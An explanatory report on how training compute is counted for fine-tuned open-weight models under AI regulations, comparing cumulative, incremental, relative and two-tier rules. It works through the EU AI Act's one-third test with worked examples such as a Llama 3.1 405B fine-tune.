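# Cumulative and incremental compute counting for fine-tuned open-weight models

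## Training compute, legal thresholds and fine-tuned open models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used it to identify models that deserve special scrutiny, placing extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set number of operations. Counting is fairly simple when one company trains a model from start to finish, but harder with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A small firm can take a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, fine-tune it by training it a little further on its own data, and publish the result under a new name. The firm may fall under rules written for the largest laboratories if the original model's operations count toward the new one, but it will almost never reach the threshold if only its own operations count.

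### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division in the number format that computers use for fractions. The similar term FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Large models need many thousands of such weeks, so training compute is expressed in powers of ten.

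For a language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through the model in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Correcting the model takes four, of which two carry the error signal back through the network and two calculate how the parameter should change.

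Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. A second method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 H100 processors, each with a peak near 10^15 FLOP/s. If those chips ran at 40% of peak, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days, which is plausible for a run of this size. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which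 is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in P. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the same convention when it tabulates the compute of several open models. Under this convention, a model with 400 billion parameters that activates 40 billion per token gets a tenth of the count of an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no law had specified how to treat these models, and recommended including the compute of every expert. The two approaches give much the same count for experts trained together, because the active-parameter formula, summed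 over all tokens, already includes the work done on each expert. They differ when someone trains the experts separately and joins them later.

### Why regulators count compute

The argument for using compute rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to perform better across tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people rely on it. Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. A developer can work out the figure cheaply before training starts, when a regulator still has time to ask for precautions. Cutting compute to avoid a threshold usually makes the model worse. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the code or the data.

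Their remaining reason is that training compute indicates how much money a developer has. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in rented computing and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold applies to rich companies and not to universities and start-ups. This reasoning fails for open-weight models, because someone who downloads one benefits from its training compute without ever having had the budget for it.

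Hooker's essay is the main critique of compute thresholds. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average daily best score among models under 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from 38.59% to 77.15%. A compute threshold also treats two models with equal FLOP the same, even if only one has had safety training. None of the policies Hooker examined justified its choice of number. Many of these comparisons, though, are between a newer small model and an older large one. They are good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but weaker evidence that compute fails to distinguish between models of the same generation. Consistent with this, Hooker proposes a threshold that moves with each year's models, used alongside other measures of risk.

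Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates only loosely with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They therefore propose using compute thresholds only to bring models to the regulator's attention. Tests of a model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs.

Later assessments have mostly kept that role for compute but consider it less reliable. Erben and colleagues found that pretraining compute had become less closely tied to capability, partly because developers now get large gains from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. They still judged compute the best indicator available before release, and advised raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that it would cover roughly the ten to twenty most advanced models. Bertuzzi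 (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

The bigger gap in training-compute thresholds is inference, the computation done when a model is used. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could match models above it if given enough inference compute. Adding inference to the total would make a model's legal status depend on how each user runs it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed European, American and British instruments and found that none attached a duty to inference compute. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough for a regulatory regime on their own.

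### The thresholds

Three numbers recur in the rest of the subject.

- **10^23 FLOP.** Under guidance from the European Commission, a model above this level that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this level the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
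- **10^26 FLOP.** This is the main American number. It triggered reports to the federal government under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, and it also appeared in California's SB 1047, which, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recount, the governor vetoed. California's later SB 53 is in force with the same figure.

The lower European threshold, 10^23, covers far more models than the upper one, 10^25. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, and even fairly small open models exceed it. *UberWeb* puts Qwen3-8B, which fits on a single good graphics card, at 1.7 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times the upper threshold but well below 10^26. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties at the lower level, but they lose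 this exemption if the model is classed as posing systemic risk. Misclassifying a model has also become more expensive, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### What fine-tuning adds

Developers build a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and in doing so picks up general knowledge and skill. All later training is called post-training, or usually fine-tuning when the aim is to adapt an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos stress that the underlying operations are the same in both stages, which differ in the amount of training, the choice of data and the effect on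 the model. The formula C ≈ 6PD therefore also applies to fine-tuning, with D now standing for the number of tokens in the new run.

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, the developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used in pretraining. They guessed the batch size, so only the order of magnitude deserves much confidence.

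Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. The research institute AllenAI used it in making its Tülu 405B model from the weights of Meta's Llama. The preference-tuning step processed about 150 million tokens. The method also runs a frozen reference copy of the model on the same text, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. Erben and colleagues put the step's total at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute Meta had used for Llama. The step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

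Reinforcement learning can take far more compute. The model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. 6PD omits the compute used to produce the answers if D covers only the tokens used in the updates. In an extreme case, the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move in self-play and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to one by the same study's figures. Among language models, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute budget for post-training.

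The amount of compute used for fine-tuning varies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the usual amount at around 1% of pretraining compute. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts the typical share below 1%. Heavy reinforcement learning is the most likely reason such figures would become outdated.

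Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, reduce the resources needed for any of these kinds of training. The fine-tuner leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a square block of 16,384 by 16,384 parameters, or about 268 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter adds two matrices, one 16,384 by 16 and the other 16 by 16,384. Their product has the same shape as the block and can be added to it. The fine-tuner therefore trains about 524,000 numbers, 0.2% of the number in the block.

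An adapter run updates far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but needs about two-thirds of the FLOP. Every frozen parameter still takes part in each prediction and carries the error signal back, so, as Erben and colleagues note, it requires four operations per token instead of six. The large saving is in memory. A fine-tuner who put only the trained parameters into the formula would understate the compute by a factor of several hundred.

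Now suppose a company fine-tunes all of Llama 3.1 405B on 400 million tokens of its own text, the equivalent of perhaps 3,000 books:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^6) ≈ 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP

The company's fine-tune took roughly 10^21 FLOP. Meta used 39,000 times as much to pretrain the base model, so the fine-tune added 0.0026% to the model's total compute. With adapters, it would have taken closer to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, which are optimistic and cover only rented computing, the base model cost about $27 million and the fine-tune under $700. The company would have to train the model on about four trillion tokens to use 10^25 FLOP of its own.

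The company's own training compute is a hundredth of the lowest threshold on the list. The total compute behind its model is nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk, and would be even if the company had trained on only a single sentence. Hooker recognized early that this total would be hard to calculate when models are released publicly between training stages, because one developer can continue where another stopped. Better record-keeping would help, but the law must still specify whose compute counts when one party builds on another's released weights. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes generally excluding the compute behind open resources that a developer obtains for free, on the grounds that anyone can already start from them. However, the version the company publishes may still have the capabilities that made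 the base model a concern.

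## Cumulative and incremental counting defined

Any rule for the company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B uses three quantities. B is the compute used to train the base model, m is the new compute the fine-tuner uses to modify it, and T is the threshold in the law. In the company's case, B was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, m was about 10^21 FLOP, and T is 10^25 FLOP, Europe's threshold for systemic risk. Lawmakers and researchers have combined these quantities in four ways.

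- Cumulative counting: B + m > T. The base model's compute and the new compute go into one sum, and the sum is compared with the threshold.
- Incremental counting: m > T. Only the new compute matters.
- The relative test: m > r × B, where r is a fixed fraction such as one third. The new compute has to be large in proportion to the base model's.
- The two-tier test: B > T and m ≥ T2. The base model must already be above the main threshold, and the new compute must reach a second, lower one.

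A derivative that passes incremental counting or the two-tier test always passes cumulative counting, because the sum B + m is at least as large as either of its parts. This does not hold for the relative test, which does not use T. A student who uses 10^18 FLOP to fine-tune a toy model trained with 2 × 10^18 has reached 50% of the base, although both figures are at least 50,000 times smaller than even the 10^23 threshold. The relative test can therefore show only that a fine-tuner has changed a model a good deal, and another rule is needed to determine whether the model is important.

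The relative test becomes lenient when B is more than three times T, because a fine-tuner can then use more than T without reaching one-third of B. A third of Llama's compute is about 1.27 × 10^25, so a fine-tuner could use 1.2 × 10^25 on Llama and stay below the one-third mark, even though that much compute would bring a model trained from scratch under the law. A two-tier test with T2 at 3 × 10^24 would apply to the same fine-tuner after a quarter of that compute.

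The rules also differ in what a fine-tuner has to know. Incremental counting requires only the fine-tuner's own records. The two-tier test also requires knowing whether the base model is above T. Cumulative counting and the relative test generally require a figure for B, which base-model providers do not always publish.

Even with good records, B and m need definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed definitions for cumulative compute. A developer who generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer who merges models by combining their weights must add up the compute used for each, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP before any further training. In distillation, where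 a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, the developer does not count the compute used to train the older model. Whether an older model's training compute counts therefore depends on the technique used to transfer its capabilities.

### Covering a model and assigning its duties

A compute threshold can determine whether the law covers a model and who owes the duties that follow, but people often treat these as one question. When one company trains and releases a model, there is rarely any doubt about who owes the duties. With an open-weight derivative, it could be at least two parties, the base-model provider or the fine-tuner, and the compute total does not show which of them owes the duties.

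The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses cumulative compute to classify models and incremental compute to decide whether a fine-tuner becomes a provider. A model is in the systemic-risk class if its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. The fine-tuned Llama's cumulative compute is far above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator can place it in that class. Its fine-tuner used only 0.0026% of the base model's compute, so it has no provider duties. The base model's provider keeps its duties for the base model.

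*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the options for the second question. A law can put duties on fine-tuners directly, though they may know little about how the base model was built. It can also put duties on base-model providers, who might have to test before release whether likely modifications would make the model dangerous, and leave a safety margin for them. But providers cannot foresee every modification. Or the law can add no new duties and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect duties on base-model providers to be necessary, and would add duties on fine-tuners where fine-tuners can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

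Rules that assign duties to fine-tuners must also set how much of the model those duties cover. In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office circulated a draft of the European guidance, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. Under that draft, a fine-tuner above the lower thresholds would have had to document only the modification, while a fine-tuner responsible for a systemic-risk model would have had to do a new assessment of the whole modified model. The same count can therefore lead to brief documentation or a full safety evaluation, and objections to cumulative counting are much stronger when it leads to a full evaluation.

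### One developer's stages and several developers' models

"Cumulative" also has two meanings. It can mean the total compute across all stages of one developer's training, or the total across different developers who built on one another's work.

There is little dispute about adding up the compute from one developer's training stages. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who owns a model somewhat below the threshold and wants a better one. If the developer trained a larger model from scratch, the law would apply. Fine-tuning the old model on a great deal of general-purpose data could produce a comparable model, with each run below the threshold but the total above it. If the law adds up the developer's own runs, the developer can't avoid it this way, and outside fine-tuners are unaffected.

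The European Commission takes this approach. It treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model, and all later training by or on behalf of the provider as part of the same model, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidance, notes that the one-third test applies only to parties other than the original provider. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 9 × 10^24, it has one model trained in two stages, but if a different company adds the 9 × 10^24, that company has modified the model and becomes a new provider.

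Adding compute across developers needs a separate justification, because it attributes to fine-tuners compute that they neither paid for nor controlled. A statute's wording may not make clear whether it requires this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a policy group's guide to the Californian law, describes the threshold as including "cumulative compute from both initial training and subsequent fine-tuning or modifications". That description fits both a law that counts only a developer's own runs and one that requires a fine-tuner to include Meta's compute.

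Casper and colleagues propose leaving out the compute behind open resources, unless the developer recently released those resources itself. Without this exception, a company could publish a half-trained model, download it and count only the compute used after that.

### The four rules on six cases

The table applies each rule to six invented cases, with T = 10^25, r = 1/3 and T2 = 3 × 10^24. Cases 1 and 2 use the numbers from the Llama fine-tune. In case 1, the fine-tuner adapts the model to a harmless speciality, such as insurance claims. In case 2, an equally small run improves a dangerous capability, such as planning work with pathogens. In case 6, four unconnected fine-tuners work one after another, each starting from the previous one's release.

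| Case | B | m | Cumulative: B + m > T | Incremental: m > T | Relative: m > B/3 | Two-tier: B > T and m ≥ T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless speciality | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^21 | Yes | No | No (0.0026%) | No, m too small |
| 2. Dangerous capability | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^21 | Yes | No | No (0.0026%) | No, m too small |
| 3. Sum just over T | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes (1.05 × 10^25) | No | No (31%) | No, B below T |
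| 4. Slightly larger run | 8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Yes (1.08 × 10^25) | No | Yes (35%) | No, B below T |
| 5. Mostly new training | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Yes (1.2 × 10^25) | No | Yes (300%) | No, B below T |
| 6. Four fine-tuners in a row | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 each | Yes, all four | No | Depends on the starting point | Depends on the starting point |

"Yes" means only that the numbers satisfy the formula. A law may use the formula to decide whether the model is covered, whether the fine-tuner is responsible, or both. Cumulative counting gives "yes" in every row. Incremental counting never does, even in case 5, where the new training would cost over $6 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

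### When the base model is already above the threshold

Once B exceeds T, cumulative counting covers the model whatever the size of m. That includes the insurance model and even an unmodified copy, where m = 0. A regulator could publish a list of base models above the threshold, and anyone who started from one of them would know that their model was covered without doing the sum.

None of the four rules can distinguish Case 1 from Case 2, because each rule's only inputs are B and m, which are the same in both cases. Changing r or T2 cannot help. For example, a T2 low enough to include the pathogen model would also include the insurance model.

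Williams and colleagues reach the same conclusion after comparing possible criteria for regulating fine-tuners. A threshold on modification compute misses changes that raise risk but take little compute, such as a short run that removes a model's safeguards. A threshold on the base model's compute does not reflect the kind or extent of the change. They also cite Davidson and colleagues, who measured improvements made after pretraining by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, though the fine-tuning involved took little compute. Some, such as better prompting, involve no training at all, so m is zero. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that training techniques yield different amounts of capability for the same compute, with the training of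 reasoning models as its main example. So m is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, let alone to whether the change is dangerous.

A regulator needs information besides compute to tell the two cases apart. The training data would show pathogen protocols in one case and insurance claims in the other, though Williams and colleagues warn that the border between hazardous and ordinary biology may be hard to draw. A test of the finished model could also provide this information, but only after the modification has been made. Compute can still help decide who has to provide it. Cumulative counting would require it of both fine-tuners and everyone else who builds on Llama, while the other three rules would require it of neither fine-tuner. The choice of rule then depends on how often cases like the pathogen one occur among the thousands like the insurance one, and on how many of those pathogen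 cases the base-model provider's own precautions would prevent.

### When the base model is below the threshold

In case 3 the answers to the two legal questions leave a gap, because the model can belong to the regulated class without anyone ever having had a duty to examine it. The base model's 8 × 10^24 FLOP is under T, so its provider never had to assess systemic risk. The fine-tuner adds 2.5 × 10^24, which brings the total above 10^25, so a law that covers models by cumulative counting would cover this one. But if the same law assigns duties by the relative test, the fine-tuner's 31% is not enough, and nobody new becomes responsible. Case 1 also produces no new responsible party, but there the base-model provider owes an assessment of the base model.

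The fine-tuner in case 4 uses another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs roughly $210,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and becomes responsible under the relative test. Cutting that run by 5% would avoid this. Williams and colleagues list the ability to stop just short among the drawbacks of any threshold on modification compute. Fine-tuners who aren't trying to avoid the threshold have a problem too, because the difference between the two cases is smaller than the error in the available estimates. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. If the true value of B in case 3 were anywhere from 5.6 to 10.4 × 10^24, the modification would amount to between 24% and 45% of it. The cumulative total would be equally uncertain, and at the bottom of that range it would be only 8.1 × 10^24, below T.

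In case 5, three-quarters of the training is new, but the two-tier test gives "no" because the base model is below T. Pistillo and Villalobos identified this gap in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's second tier applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. Fine-tuning a model just below the main threshold would apparently not have counted, however large the run.

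The AI Office draft had a remedy. It used the two-tier test for base models above 10^25 and cumulative counting for those below, provided that the fine-tuner knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the systemic risk of a base model below the threshold, so its provider could not have dealt with the risks of the larger derivative. In symbols, the fine-tuner would be responsible if

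(B > T and m > T2) or (B ≤ T and B + m > T)

This combination makes the fine-tuners in cases 3, 4 and 5 responsible and leaves out those in cases 1 and 2. Its drawback is that the amount of compute a fine-tuner can add jumps sharply at T. A fine-tuner who starts from a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can add only 10^23 before becoming responsible, while one who starts from a model just above 10^25 can add 3 × 10^24, thirty times as much. This jump is defensible if the provider of the larger base model has done a serious assessment that also holds for modified versions. If the assessment was poor, or no longer applies because someone removed the safeguards, there is little reason to allow more added compute for the more capable model.

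### Chains of fine-tuners

Case 6 begins with an open model at 9 × 10^24. Four fine-tuners then work in sequence. The first adds 1.8 × 10^24 and publishes the result, and each later one starts from the previous version. Cumulative compute passes the threshold T at the first step, so cumulative counting covers all four derivatives, though each fine-tuner has used less than a fifth of T.

The result of the relative test depends on which model is the baseline. A law can use the latest parent, the version the fine-tuner downloaded, as the baseline for each run, or use the original model as the baseline for everything added so far.

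| Fine-tuner | Total compute afterwards | New run as a share of the latest parent | All runs so far as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08 × 10^25 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 1.26 × 10^25 | 17% | 40% |
| Third | 1.44 × 10^25 | 14% | 60% |
| Fourth | 1.62 × 10^25 | 13% | 80% |

When each fine-tuner's compute is measured against the latest parent's, no fine-tuner reaches a third, and the shares shrink as the parent grows. In a longer chain, ten fine-tuners who each added 30% of their parent's compute would multiply the original compute almost fourteenfold without any of them becoming responsible.

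When the fine-tuners' compute is added up and compared with the original model's, the second fine-tuner crosses the threshold, even though its run is the same size as the first one's. Whether the third and fourth fine-tuners also have obligations depends on whether the count restarts. If it restarts with the second fine-tuner's release as the new original, their runs together add only 29% to that model's compute, and neither has obligations. If the count continues from the first model, both do. A law could also compare each fine-tuner's own run with the original, in which case all four are at 20% and none has obligations.

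The two-tier test raises the same difficulty. The first fine-tuner starts from a model below T. The other three start from models above T, but each adds less than T2. If the law added up their runs from the point where the chain passed T, the third fine-tuner would bring the total to 3.6 × 10^24 and meet the test.

Existing texts leave much of this unspecified. The European Commission compares a modification with "the original model" and gives no example of a chain. Pistillo and Villalobos, who propose their own version of the relative test, would count fine-tuning that passes their limit "in one instance or in the aggregate". That wording covers a series of small runs but does not specify whether runs by unconnected developers should be added together.

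Adding up compute from unrelated developers' runs serves the purpose of a threshold, but it can be unfair to the developer who happens to cross it. It is also possible only if later fine-tuners can find out how much compute earlier ones used. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from European food law, which requires each business to be able to identify its supplier and its customer. A chain of models could require less information. If every fine-tuner published a running total with the weights, the fourth would need only the third's total to calculate B, though a test relative to the original model would also require that model's compute.

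## The European Union's one-third test for fine-tuners

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act bases the presumption of systemic risk on cumulative training compute, but the Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes another organisation's model becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties. In July 2025, the European Commission set a relative threshold for fine-tuning compute of one third of the base model's training compute.

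### What the cumulative total includes

Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It does not mention weights taken from another developer. Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them, with no exception for weights that someone else trained. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B therefore starts from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The April 2025 draft had the same rule.

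Developers do not have to include in the total any compute used for safety testing and other evaluations, for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, or for training separate reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download.

The annex defines training compute in two ways. The broad, cumulative definition applies to systemic-risk models and to determining whether a model is one. For all other models, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. The difference could be large in reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a fine-tuner who generates four answers for every one used in an update uses eight operations on generation for every six on training. The cumulative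 definition includes all fourteen, but the narrower one may include only the six for training, because the Commission has not explained whether generating an answer "directly" contributes to the update that follows.

### One third of the base model's compute

Recital 97 says that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", and leaves it there. To decide when this happens, the Commission borrowed a principle from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product can count as new after changes important enough to alter its original performance, purpose or type. Applied to AI, this makes a fine-tuner a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As the European Commission repeats in its 2026 list of frequently asked questions, the indicator of such a change is the compute ratio:

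m > B/3

The one-third test is equivalent to asking whether the fine-tuner used more than a quarter of the derivative's total training compute. That share is often easier to find than the ratio of fine-tuning compute to the original model's compute.

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators, and companies building on it, need new documentation. The fine-tuner will probably also have used a lot of new data, so the duties on copyright and on summarising the training content apply too. If the base model was already in the systemic-risk class, the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk, and so could not have covered it in its own assessment.

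The reason for a relative test, as opposed to a fixed number of operations, is that the same modification costs more on a larger model. The formula for training compute makes this plain. If the base model has P parameters and its provider trained it on D tokens, and a fine-tuner trains all of those parameters on d new tokens, then

m/B = (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d/D

The number of parameters cancels out of the one-third test, so someone doing ordinary full fine-tuning becomes a provider if they train on more than a third as many tokens as the base-model provider did. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its fine-tuners can use 5.2 trillion before they become providers. With low-rank adapters, which need about two-thirds of the FLOP per token, they can use 7.8 trillion.

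The Commission wanted to treat fine-tuners equally regardless of model size, and it is right that a fixed threshold would not do this. Under a threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a fine-tuner could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 69 billion tokens but Llama 3.1 405B on only 1.4 billion.

It does not explain why the limit should also rise with the amount of data used to train the base model. Two models with 8 billion parameters each might be trained on 2 trillion and 16 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on the same further trillion. Both fine-tuning runs use the same text and the same amount of compute, but that compute is 50% of the first model's original training compute and about 6% of the second's. One possible defence is that a trillion more tokens should change a model less if it has already learned from 16 trillion. That may be true of general ability, but it is much less obvious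 for a dangerous speciality that was rare in the original data.

The ratio is also only an indicator. Under the Commission's underlying standard, a fine-tuner whose short run taught a model to plan work with pathogens could be a provider. The guidelines leave some room for this reading, since they call for case-by-case assessment. However, the Commission included explicit exceptions, in both directions, in its 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models but none in the one-third criterion. In its General FAQ, the Commission also tells fine-tuners that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A fine-tuner with a small run could reasonably rely on that sentence, and the guidelines include no test of the modified model's behaviour that would override it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025)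 points out that the guidelines also don't identify who is responsible for a modification below one third.

### What a fine-tuner owes above one third

For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the fine-tuner's duties are fairly light, because Recital 109 limits them to the modification. The fine-tuner can add a description of the changes and the new data sources to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. A fine-tuner based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a compliance guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggests that fine-tuners would mostly need this documentation for other purposes.

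The duties shrink further, to the copyright policy and the training summary, if the fine-tuner publishes the derivative under a free and open-source licence and earns nothing from access to it. The exemption depends on how the fine-tuner releases its own model, so a company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the derivative closed does not get it.

If a fine-tuner of a systemic-risk model uses more than one third of the base model's training compute, the European Commission presumes that the derivative is also a systemic-risk model. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining its method. It also takes on the full duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The guidelines apply recital 109's limit to the documentation and copyright duties, but not to these. Limiting these duties would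 be hard to justify, because a model's risk comes from everything it has learned, and assessing only the fine-tuning would mean little.

The fine-tuner can contest the classification by arguing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The fine-tuner bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the classification.

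The presumption changes nothing for a base model above 10^25 FLOP, because the sum B + m also exceeds 10^25 and Article 51(2) already applies. The presumption matters when the Commission has designated a base model below that threshold as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as its reach or tested capabilities.

A derivative can also enter the class when its base model was outside it, as when a fine-tuner adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 3 × 10^24. The two rules leave a gap only when the total passes 10^25 FLOP but the fine-tuner has added no more than a third of the base model's compute. The total is then at most four-thirds of the base model's compute, so the gap covers only base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. These are, however, among the strongest models whose providers have never had to assess systemic risk.

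### From the April draft to the July text

The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft used fixed numbers. It set the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the later figure, and a fine-tuner would have taken on the ordinary duties after using a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^21. For the systemic-risk duties, section 3.2.2 set a fixed limit of a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the base model was already classed as having systemic risk, and used cumulative counting for all other base models.

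The table shows how much new compute would trigger each set of duties for three base models. The middle model is hypothetical and illustrates the effect just below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Base model | Ordinary duties, April draft | Ordinary duties, July text | Systemic-risk duties, April draft | Systemic-risk duties, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10^24) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
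| Invented model (9 × 10^24) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 |

The biggest change is in the ordinary duties. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the draft would have made someone a provider after they spent about $2,300 on computing to modify Llama 3.1 405B. Under the July text, they would have to spend $8.9 million. The AI Office had expected few modifications to reach the draft's threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the $2,300 figure. A fine-tune as large as Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama, which used roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would have exceeded that threshold a hundredfold.

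For the systemic-risk duties, the July text is more lenient than the draft toward fine-tuners of the largest models and of those just under 10^25 FLOP, and makes no difference for a small model such as Qwen3-8B. It is stricter in one unusual case, when the Commission designates a model trained with much less compute than 10^25 FLOP. For example, if the designated model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fine-tuner reaches the one-third threshold at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, half the draft's fixed figure.

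The AI Office had justified its fixed figure for systemic-risk models with the surprisingly strong assumption that no modification by a fine-tuner at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The July guidelines dropped that statement and kept the milder expectation that few modifications would meet the test for now. They also dropped the instruction that a fine-tuner with systemic-risk duties should redo the assessment for the whole modified model, though the general duty to assess the model remains.

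The two texts also have opposite effects on fine-tuners that do not know the base model's total compute. The draft favoured them, because it required a fine-tuner to add up the compute only if it knew that total or could reasonably be expected to know it. The July text instead lowers the threshold when the information is missing.

The July text also benefited base-model providers. The draft would have applied similar fixed thresholds to a provider's changes to its own model. Above about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP of further training, the result would have counted as a distinct model with its own documentation and training summary. Above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would presumably have needed its own risk assessment. Under the July text, all such changes count as work on a single model, and the provider must keep that model's documents up to date and assess its risks continuously.

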